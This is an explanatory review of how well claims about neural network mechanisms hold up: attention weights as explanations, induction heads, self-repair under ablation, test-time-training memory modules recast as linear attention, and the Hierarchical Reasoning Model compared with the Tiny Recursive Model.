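Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks with equal weights on every word. On two news-sorting tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so those tasks barely needed attention and could not settle the argument. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

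Next they trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original while using different weights. Its training loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the difference between the two networks' predictions ŷ, KL measures the difference between their attention weights α, and a and b mark the new network and the original. This worked on all four remaining tasks, with F1 scores close to the original ones. But for a given change in the predictions, the weights usually moved much less than in the text-by-text search.

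Another test transferred the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. The weights from the network trained to differ did much worse than the originals on three of the four tasks but equally well on anaemia records.

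In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the correlation tests were convincing and confirmed that a network can reach the same predictions with quite different attention weights on some classification tasks. They said this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights. The finding may not extend to other kinds of task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the same training method failed to produce different weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

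The claim about attention weights partly survives. The weights are informative about which words matter, but they do not reliably show what a particular prediction depended on, and finding that out requires an intervention. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to chosen parts of the prompt in transformers saved at different stages of training. This revealed that the part of the prompt controlling the answer changed during training, which was not visible in the raw weights.

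### Heads that continue repeated patterns

A claim about induction heads has fared better. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer stores at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to the position where that stored token matches the current one.

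*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads by giving models random sequences of tokens that were then repeated. A head qualified if it attended to the earlier copy of the token that should come next and raised that token's probability. Because the sequences were random, the models could not have predicted the repeated tokens from word patterns in their training data.

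"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" claimed that certain attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. It also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that these heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text, such as worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. The paper measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small models, switching off induction heads greatly reduced this difference. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper called it "preliminary and indirect".

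Later experiments support the narrow claim. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch but excluded from the loss the 31.7 per cent of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than that of an ordinary model. They also trained a control model that excluded equally many tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for the model trained without the copying signal. The drop was therefore not caused by training on fewer tokens.

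*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component for copying. These models copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The two experiments suggest that induction heads develop largely because copying is useful, and that fewer develop when training stops rewarding copying or another component does it.

Ablating a single induction head gives less consistent results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small models and compared the damage with that from removing 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models from the OPT and Pythia families but weak or absent in GPT-2. Removing the same layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately, did as much damage or more.

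### A careful test in GPT-2

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) studied this question using GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts, selected the five heads with the largest effects, and tested them on 100 new prompts.

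Removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412, which cut its probability by about a third. The average effect was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets of other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads. Huang chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured them on another, so luck in the selection cannot explain the gap.

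Accuracy would have been a poor measure on both tasks because it can miss damage that log-probability can show. GPT-2 small scored 0 per cent on the second task, simple addition, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy and every head would have looked unneeded (a floor effect). On the copying task the model scored 99.5 per cent, and near that ceiling removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing any answers.

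Ablation results also depend on how researchers switch off a head. Huang audited code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the matrix W^O had mixed all the heads, so the slice did not belong to any one of them. The effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

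These results don't show that the five heads perform induction, and Huang doesn't claim that they do. Three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads themselves, because no earlier head could have recorded the preceding tokens for them. They might still pass that information to an induction head in a later layer. The damage may also not have been specific to copying. Ablating the five heads hurt copying more than addition, but in a bigger run this difference was well within the range produced by ablating random heads (p = 0.274).

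Zeroing a head also gives later layers inputs that did not occur in training, and part of the 0.412 may come from that disruption. Huang did not repeat the test with average values in place of zeros. Li and Janson's results for the same model suggest that the disruption could be large, although zeroing random heads also causes it and had far smaller effects.

### Learning from examples in larger models

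The broader hypothesis has not held up as well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find these, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered:

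S = f( p̃ | a := ā )[y] − f( p̃ )[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average on intact prompts for that task, and f(·)[y] is the probability of the correct answer y.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, giving them ten examples of each task. They removed the top-scoring induction heads or function-vector heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, but some heads scored highly on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads.

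The results differed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two abilities, predicting text that repeats itself and learning a task from examples. A model can improve at the first without improving at the second.

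Induction heads might still be necessary during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads help function-vector heads develop.

Şahin and colleagues tested this idea by training a model without the copying signal. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it scored 19.5 per cent with five examples, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. A model can still gain by copying on some of these tasks, when an example happens to have the same answer as the question. With such examples excluded, the model trained without the signal scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. Weakening induction heads did not stop the model from learning tasks from examples, and may even have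 helped. However, the main results come from one training run per condition, and some induction heads remained. A stricter version, whose copying was 89 per cent less accurate, did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 tasks that showed a significant difference in the standard test.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short repeated sequences to the training text. This made the heads more active but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads reduced performance more than removing random heads, with the largest drop in models trained only on ordinary text. Their models had at most 1 billion parameters, so these results do not contradict the finding that induction heads matter less in larger models.

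Even copying depends on more than a few heads in many models. Yang and colleagues gave 17 models prompts that defined endings for made-up words, then asked for a combination of endings that no example showed. Copying the nearest example gave a different answer from applying the definitions, and about a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Switching off the heads that most favoured copying weakened this preference but did not remove it, and no set of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking attention to the copied ending. They also trained a smaller model further with a penalty that almost stopped ten such heads from attending to that ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

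The narrow claim that induction heads copy earlier text has survived, although other parts of a model also contribute to copying. The broader hypothesis that they account for most in-context learning fits small models and the prediction of repetitive text, but in larger models other heads account for most learning from examples.

### How much the rest of the model compensates

Ablations of single heads can also miss a real contribution because of self-repair by later parts of the model. Measuring self-repair takes two versions of the same ablation. Let y be the model's score for the correct answer. Then

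total effect = y(part removed, later parts free to respond) − y(intact)

direct effect = y(part removed, later parts held at their intact values) − y(intact)

compensation = total effect − direct effect

Researchers find a head's direct effect by recording the later parts' outputs in the intact model, then removing the head while holding those outputs fixed. Suppose the intact model scores 5. Removing a head lowers the score to 3 when the later parts are held fixed, a direct effect of −2, but only to 4.4 when they can respond, a total effect of −0.6. The later parts therefore make up 1.4 of the 2 points lost. An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect, so it would understate the head's contribution by 70 per cent.

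Real compensation can be about that large. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,208 factual prompts. At the layer where self-repair was strongest, compensation rose by about 0.69 points for every point of direct damage, and a straight-line fit explained 92 per cent of the variation. Compensation was weaker at other layers, and the 0.69 figure is not an estimate for a typical attention head.

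A total effect near zero therefore has several possible causes. The head may contribute nothing. It may contribute a great deal, and so have a large direct effect, while later parts of the model compensate for its removal. Or another part may already supply the same information, in which case even the direct effect can be zero. Because the total effect is near zero in all three cases, one ablation is not enough to conclude that the head does not matter.

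Self-repair affects how to read the earlier experiments. Michel and colleagues described most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model", and their single removals could show no more than that. Yin and Steinhardt's result for induction heads is also a total effect, so those heads may contribute more to the intact model than the small drop in accuracy suggests. Self-repair cannot account for the large drop they found for function-vector heads, because it makes damage look smaller. Şahin and colleagues' retrained model is better evidence on whether learning from examples requires strong induction heads, but it might have learned another way to do what those heads do in an ordinary model.

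## Memory modules that learn at test time

Softmax attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so it needs more storage and computation as the text gets longer. Several groups have replaced some or all of this list with a small neural network of fixed size, which the model continues to train while it reads. They describe this network as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values in its parameters. In 2026 researchers at NVIDIA retrained two such models with the storage step reversed, and performance barely changed. How strongly this counts against the memory explanation depends on some algebra, and partly on what "memory" means.

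### Writing and reading

A test-time training layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q for each token, as attention does. The layer contains a small network f. To write a token, the layer updates the parameters of f with a step of gradient descent on a loss that compares f(k) with v, often ‖f(k) − v‖². To read, it feeds q through the updated f and passes the output to the rest of the model. The layer resets f to its starting parameters for each new text.

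Training therefore happens in two nested loops. The inner loop changes f while the model reads. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets everything else, including the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. The outer loop optimises the model's final predictions, whether or not f reproduces the values accurately.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, introduced the best-known design of this kind at Google. Their module updates its parameters M by

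M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t),  with ℓ = ‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

Here θ_t is the step size, S_t is a momentum term that carries over part of the previous update, and α_t is a weight decay that shrinks old contents. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the module's output for a key is far from that key's value. They describe the updates as memorizing, the weight decay as forgetting, and the response to a query as retrieving a memory. They argue that a network with several layers can store a long history better than a single matrix.

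Their ablation started from the memory module alone, without attention, and changed one part at a time.

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Attention added, memory as context | 26.67 | 48.65% | 97.95% |
| Attention added, memory as gate | 25.70 | 48.60% | 96.70% |
| Attention added, memory as layer | 25.91 | 47.87% | 96.91% |
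| Single matrix instead of deep network | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| No weight decay | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| No persistent memory | 27.63 | 46.35% | 92.49% |

"Persistent memory" is a set of trained vectors that stay the same for every text. Every part improved every score, which supports the performance claims, but there is weaker evidence for why the parts help. The convolution only blends neighbouring tokens, yet removing it raised perplexity more than replacing the deep memory with a matrix did. The long-context scores fit the memory explanation better, because they fell by 5.6 to 7.3 points without momentum, weight decay or depth, but by only 2.4 without the convolution. None of these versions switched off the updates or disconnected the values from their keys, so the table cannot show whether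 the module helps by storing key-value pairs.

### Four tests of the memory explanation

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on two related designs with public code. The first, LaCT, updates its inner network on large blocks of tokens. It was tested in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a model that draws a scene from a new camera angle. The second, ViTTT, classifies images. Both use a simpler inner loss, −f(k)·v, which falls as the output's component along v grows.

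In their first test, they took trained LaCT models and increased the number of inner gradient steps. The inner loss fell, so f fitted the pairs better, but the models' results got steadily worse in both language and view synthesis. They argued that if the module worked by storing pairs accurately, a better fit should at least not make results worse.

Their own later explanation weakens this argument. The outer loop had trained the rest of the model for the original number of steps, so extra steps produced outputs that the rest of the model had never learned to use. A genuine memory could fail the test for the same reason.

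Other designs do benefit from extra fitting. In *GradMem* (2026), Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues trained a model to write a text into a few input vectors by gradient descent and then answer questions without seeing the text. More gradient steps let it store more key–value pairs. The outer loop trained through these writing steps, so the model had learned to use their results. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) tested whether a model could retrieve one of five codes hidden in a long text. Letting the model reread the text and update its memory again raised accuracy above 70 per cent.

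In the second test, Liu and colleagues replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, which pushes f(k) away from v, and trained new models from scratch. In the fourth test, they used each token's key instead of its query when reading from the module. The table gives the results of both tests. PSNR measures how closely a generated picture matches the real one, and higher is better.

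| Version | Language (perplexity) | New views (PSNR) | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The important result is that neither change made the language model much worse. Both slightly improved it, but Liu and colleagues gave one figure per model, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the improvements may be due to chance.

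For the third test, they plotted the queries and keys of a trained LaCT model in two dimensions and found that they formed separate clusters. Since f is trained on keys, they argued, its outputs are unreliable for queries that differ so much from the keys. This is the weakest of the four tests, because they made no such plot for softmax attention, which also uses separate matrices to produce queries and keys.

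The fourth test, which used keys as queries, also lacked a comparison. Liu and colleagues expected the same change to badly damage ordinary attention, but did not report trying it. Ordinary attention could in principle still retrieve information, because tokens with similar keys can look up each other's values. The test does show that these models don't need a separate query.

### From gradient descent to linear attention

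Liu and colleagues proposed that the layers are a form of linear attention, an older and cheaper relative of softmax attention. Linear attention uses the product of query and key directly as the weight on each value. With all vectors written as rows, the output is

o = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = q Σᵢ kᵢᵀvᵢ = qS

The sum S = Σᵢ kᵢᵀvᵢ is a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The model adds kᵀv to S for each new token and can then discard that token's key and value.

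To see the connection, split the inner network into its last layer, a matrix W, and everything before it, φ:

f(x) = φ(x) W

By the chain rule, the gradient of the inner loss L with respect to W is φ(k)ᵀ ∂L/∂f(k). One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore gives

W′ = W + φ(k)ᵀv̂,  where v̂ = −η ∂L/∂f(k)

This has the same form as the update to S, with φ(k) as the key and v̂ as the value. Reading with a query q then gives

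o = φ′(q)W′ = φ′(q)W + (φ′(q)·φ(k)) v̂

where φ′ is φ after its own update. The second term is a value weighted by the product of a query and a key, as in linear attention. Over a whole text, the output becomes

o_t = φ_{t+1}(q_t) ( W₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀv̂ᵢ )

The proof requires the last layer to be linear with no bias (an added constant). If the last step were nonlinear, the updates would not add up in this way.

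The same algebra explains the result for gradient ascent. With the loss −f(k)·v, the derivative ∂L/∂f(k) is −v, so v̂ = ηv. Gradient ascent changes this to −ηv. But v is the token's vector multiplied by a trained matrix, W_V, and the outer loop can learn −W_V instead. The two minus signs then cancel, and the model computes the same thing as before. The signs also cancel in the earlier layers of f, because their gradients are proportional to v as well.

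Reversing a component's stated function is normally a strict test, but retraining undermined it here. Gradient ascent teaches the module to return −v when it receives the key k. Since −v contains the same information as v, the surrounding layers can learn to reverse the sign.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, made this objection precise by proving that descent and ascent give identical outputs if the starting weights of the last layer and the matrix applied to its output both change sign. Equal scores after retraining therefore cannot by themselves show that there is no memory, because the retrained model may be doing the same computation. Hu also found that the ascent option in the ViTTT code reversed only one of the inner network's two branches, so the image-classification result came from only a partial reversal.

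Hu then changed the updates in models that were already trained, so the other layers could not adapt to the change. He used TTT-Linear, an earlier design, and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change to the finished model | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Error correction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Updates switched off | 54.18 | 50.56 |
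| Updates reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

These models depend heavily on their inner updates and the direction of those updates. As with other test-time ablations, some of the damage comes from giving later layers inputs that were absent from training. The results are also consistent with both the memory and linear attention explanations, since a linear attention model would also perform worse if it stopped updating S.

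The row on error correction concerns a real difference between the two inner losses. With a squared-error loss, and the constant factor absorbed into η, the written value is

v̂ = η( v − f(k) )

With a squared-error loss, the module writes only the difference between the new value and what it already returns for that key, so the new value gradually replaces the old one. With LaCT's loss, it adds the new value to the old one. TTT-Linear uses a squared error on a normalized output, and removing the part of the gradient that comes from the module's own prediction raised perplexity by about 3 per cent. That part of the gradient therefore contributed little on this one novel, but Hu did not test texts in which a fact changes, where replacing old values should matter most.

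Gradient ascent with a squared-error loss gives η(f(k) − v), and reversing the sign of v does not restore the original formula. Hu trained a small classifier from scratch with each direction, using three random starting points. It reached 79.5 per cent accuracy with descent and 70.4 per cent with ascent. Titans also uses a squared error, so Liu and colleagues' result for gradient ascent may not apply to it.

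### Removing the parts one by one

If LaCT is linear attention with additions, removing the additions should not hurt performance much. Liu and colleagues removed them in six steps and retrained the models. Each row keeps all the changes above it. Where a change does not apply to a model, the row repeats the previous figure.

| Change | Language (perplexity) | New views (PSNR) | Image classification |
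|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| 1. Update only the last layer of f | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| 2. Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% |
| 3. Replace f with a single matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| 4. Remove the separate step size for each token | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| 5. Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| 6. Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

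The first step gave the best result on all three tasks. Training the earlier layers of f on each text was at best unnecessary, although it should have made f a more capable memory. After five steps, the inner network was a single matrix trained without momentum, and its perplexity was still lower than the original's.

Orthogonalization was the exception. It replaces each update matrix with a nearby one that has about the same strength in every direction, so that a few dominant patterns cannot drown out the rest. Removing it raised perplexity by 0.83, the largest change in the table. (ViTTT does not use it, so the last step removed a simpler rescaling of the gradient there.)

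The final model, plain linear attention, was 0.37 worse than the original in perplexity and 0.87 worse than the best version, in which only the last layer was updated. Liu and colleagues report both differences, but their introduction describes the 0.87 as the advantage of the "full TTT model" rather than of that version. The 0.37 shows how much the published design improved on linear attention, while the 0.87 is a better guide to what the additions can contribute when researchers keep only the useful ones.

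Orthogonalization is also where the derivation is weakest. LaCT adds the contributions of many tokens and then orthogonalizes the sum, while Liu and colleagues' formula orthogonalizes each token's contribution before adding them. The two results are not generally equal, because orthogonalization is not linear. The derivation therefore does not exactly reduce LaCT to linear attention when it includes orthogonalization, the one addition that clearly helped the language model.

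A second gap concerns the original LaCT, which updates all the layers of f. In ordinary linear attention, each token's query, key and value depend only on that token's vector. But in LaCT's formula for o_t, φ changes as the model processes text, so the effective queries and keys depend on all the earlier text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot write the output as a simple weighted sum over past tokens. With LaCT's loss, the match with linear attention is exact only in the simplified versions that keep φ fixed and omit normalization and orthogonalization.

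Updating only the last layer and removing the normalization lets a computer process the tokens in parallel instead of one block after another. This made the layer up to four times faster in use and made training a whole language model 1.19 times faster.

The results conflict with the Titans ablation on two points. Removing momentum lowered perplexity by 0.15 in LaCT but raised it by 1.97 in Titans. Replacing the deep network with a matrix lowered perplexity by 0.08 in LaCT but raised it by 1.48 in Titans. Both sets of results may be correct, because the designs use different losses and Liu and colleagues removed momentum only after four other changes. Still, the results show that findings about one of these modules may not apply to another.

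### Whether linear attention is a memory

Researchers had long described linear attention as a memory when Liu and colleagues presented it as an alternative to memorization. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) traces the idea of storing temporary associations in fast-changing weights to Schmidhuber's 1992 work. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues connected such weights to linear attention and tested how well they retrieve and overwrite associations. Behrouz and colleagues themselves wrote that linear attention compresses keys and values into a "matrix-valued memory".

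A small example shows why the description fits. Suppose S holds two pairs, S = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂, with keys of length 1. Reading with the query k₁ gives

k₁S = (k₁·k₁) v₁ + (k₁·k₂) v₂ = v₁ + (k₁·k₂) v₂

If the keys are perpendicular, the second term is zero and the output is v₁. If their dot product is 0.3, the output is v₁ + 0.3v₂. The matrix stores associations that a query can retrieve, with more interference as it fills up. A module shown to be linear attention may therefore still store associations.

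The dispute is partly about what "memory" means. If it means a state that carries associations from earlier text to later predictions, none of the four tests is strong evidence against calling these modules memory. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), a later work on LaCT, still uses the word in roughly this sense. It calls the storing of context "memory" and the changing weights "state".

Liu and colleagues argued against a more specific claim, that the module works like a lookup table and that fitting the pairs more accurately makes the model better. Designers had used that claim to justify deeper inner networks and more elaborate optimizers. For LaCT, the six-step table is good evidence against it, and stronger than the gradient-ascent test, because retraining could not restore the removed parts. On this evidence, the memory explanation survives in part for LaCT and ViTTT. The modules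 may well store associations, but most of the components meant to improve the storage did not improve the results.

### Evidence on Titans itself

Liu and colleagues did not test Titans because no official implementation was available. They expect their results to extend to it, since its memory network meets the conditions of their theorem. The theorem alone would not establish whether depth and momentum are necessary in Titans, and the published ablation suggests that they help there.

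Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) reimplemented Titans in *Titans Revisited*. They had to guess at several details, such as whether the blocks can be stacked and how many attention heads each block has. Their models were small and processed sequences of at most 512 tokens, usually in chunks of 32 to 128.

The memory module helped in Di Nepi and colleagues' tests. When the model had to fill in missing words in news articles, removing the module lowered accuracy from 5.51 to 5.23 per cent. In film recommendation, where a score of 1 means that the right film always comes first, the model scored 0.437 with memory and persistent tokens and 0.342 with attention alone. But a standard model that didn't split its input into chunks did slightly better on both tasks, with 5.58 per cent and 0.445. Di Nepi and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the chunking, which the memory only partly made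 up for. The persistent tokens made little difference to the word task, in line with their small effect in the original ablation.

They also froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory module on new articles, using its key–value loss. After 50 passes through the articles, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly fell. They concluded that updating the memory alone is not enough for meaningful learning at test time. However, the Titans explanation is about a different ability from the one they tested. A module could store the names from the start of an article until its end without making the model better at articles in general.

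*Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026), co-written by one of the designers of Titans, provides more direct evidence. Pan and Behrouz took an already trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters and restricted attention in its first four layers to short segments. They then added Titans-style memory modules to those layers and trained only the additions. In one test, the model must retrieve a single fact hidden in a long text.

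| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Segmented attention, no memory | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Segmented attention with memory | 96.0% | 88.0% | 78.7% |

The recovery is striking, but the model without memory is not a matched control, because it received no further training after its attention was changed. The later layers could also still attend to the whole text. The added modules may therefore have helped partly by repairing the disrupted early layers, with the later layers retrieving the fact.

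Another experiment also restricted attention in the later layers. On questions about long stories, accuracy was 26.8 per cent without the modules, 35.2 per cent with them and 43.3 per cent with full attention. On questions about long medical records, the corresponding figures were 15.8, 32.3 and 54.3 per cent. This is stronger evidence that the modules carry information from earlier text, although some of the gain could come from the extra training, which included practice questions from the same collection of stories. Filling the modules with the contents of a different document would separate the two effects.

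Pan and Behrouz describe the role of the inner loss more cautiously than the original paper. They call the reconstruction of key–value pairs "a surrogate for useful memory", because a later query may match no stored key exactly and need to combine several values. They also tried training the modules to reproduce what full attention would have retrieved from the earlier text, and found it ineffective. Training them to improve next-token prediction instead worked better.

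## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network modelled on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast module for detailed work. It takes the comparison with the brain further than Titans, which borrowed terms from human memory. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) credited this design with the network's strong results on puzzles. Later tests traced most of the gain to a different part of the method, a loop that trains the network to revise its own answers.

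HRM's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. HRM, with only 27 million parameters, solved 40.3 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, often reported as 41 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, solved 34.5 per cent.

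### Two modules inside a loop

HRM's two modules are small transformers of identical design. The fast module keeps an internal state z_L, and the slow module keeps a state z_H. For an encoded puzzle x, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The fast module runs twice for each run of the slow one. One pass consists of two such cycles, after which HRM reads a complete answer from z_H without having written out any reasoning in words. HRM can make up to 16 passes, each starting from the states the previous one reached. These repeated passes form the outer cycle, called the refinement loop. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters after every pass. HRM also learns to estimate when to stop.

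Wang and colleagues argued that ordinary recurrent networks settle into a stable state too early, after which further steps have no effect. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new context and restarts its computation. In their account, the slow module directs the overall strategy and the fast module carries out the search.

The paper's main evidence was a comparison with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which solved about half as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as HRM. But by the paper's own description, HRM adds both the hierarchy and a learned mechanism for stopping the loop, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced the gain.

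Wang and colleagues also reported a parallel between HRM and the brain in the participation ratio, which measures roughly how many independent directions a network's state varies in. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for HRM's slow module and 30 for its fast one, compared with about 41 for both in an untrained copy. Higher areas of the mouse cortex similarly have larger ratios than lower areas. They called this evidence "correlational" and left open whether HRM's performance depends on the difference between its modules.

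### Replacing the hierarchy

In August 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32 per cent of 100 hidden puzzles. The drop from 41 per cent was on the high side of normal variation, but a model that had merely overfitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10 per cent or less. The performance claim therefore held up reasonably well.

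To test the claim about why HRM works, ARC Prize replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters and kept the rest of the method. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two performed equally well with a single pass. HRM did better with more passes, but its lead shrank as the number of passes grew further.

This comparison was close to a matched control, but HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The lack of tuning also put the transformer at a disadvantage. But HRM did worse when its modules ran more or fewer times per pass than in the original design, so the update schedule had some effect. The hierarchy may contribute a few points on ARC-AGI-1, but it cannot account for a doubling of the score.

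The refinement loop had a much larger effect. Allowing two passes instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. These limits applied during training, so ARC Prize also varied the number of passes at test time alone. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Adding more passes at test time helped much less.

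Most of the refinement loop's benefit on ARC-AGI-1 arises in training. Only a small part comes from the model repeatedly correcting its answer to a puzzle at test time, despite what the name "refinement loop" suggests. Wang and colleagues had themselves reported that extra passes at test time brought minimal gains on these puzzles but helped on Sudoku.

### Puzzle labels and altered copies

HRM normally trains on examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles, but not on the answers to the evaluation puzzles' test grids. ARC Prize also trained HRM without the other 560 puzzles. It still solved 31 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, about three quarters of its normal score.

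HRM receives one grid and a puzzle label, a trained vector that identifies the puzzle. The input does not include the puzzle's examples alongside its test grid, so training has to associate each label with the right rule. The model cannot be applied to a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. ARC Prize likened this to an earlier method by Liao and Gu, which trains on each puzzle separately and solves 21 per cent of puzzles.

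Each puzzle has only two or three examples from which to learn its rule, so the method uses task augmentation, which rotates, flips and recolours each puzzle to make up to 1,000 altered copies, each with its own label. At test time, HRM solves the altered versions, reverses the changes and takes a vote among the answers. ARC Prize found that 300 copies did nearly as well as 1,000, and even 30 came within 4 per cent of the best result. The copies mattered more for training than for voting.

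The original authors told ARC Prize that they had tried giving earlier versions of HRM a puzzle's examples directly. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but they used labels for the small ARC set because labels did much better there. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison. If it is right, HRM relies on labels because ARC has too little data, and this may not be a limit of the architecture.

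### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the hierarchy altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both kinds of update. It keeps two states, but gives them a simpler interpretation, in which y is the current answer and z is working space:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

With 7 million parameters, TRM solved 44.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3 per cent for HRM. ARC Prize gave the TRM paper first place in its 2025 paper awards.

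TRM also computes the gradient differently during training. To save memory, HRM backpropagates through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies once the states have stopped changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that HRM makes only four updates before applying the shortcut, too few for the states to settle, and trained TRM by backpropagating through a full round of updates instead. The table shows how changing one feature of TRM at a time affected its results on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

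| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two updates | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Fewer updates per pass | 73.7% |
| HRM's shortcut for the gradient | 56.5% |

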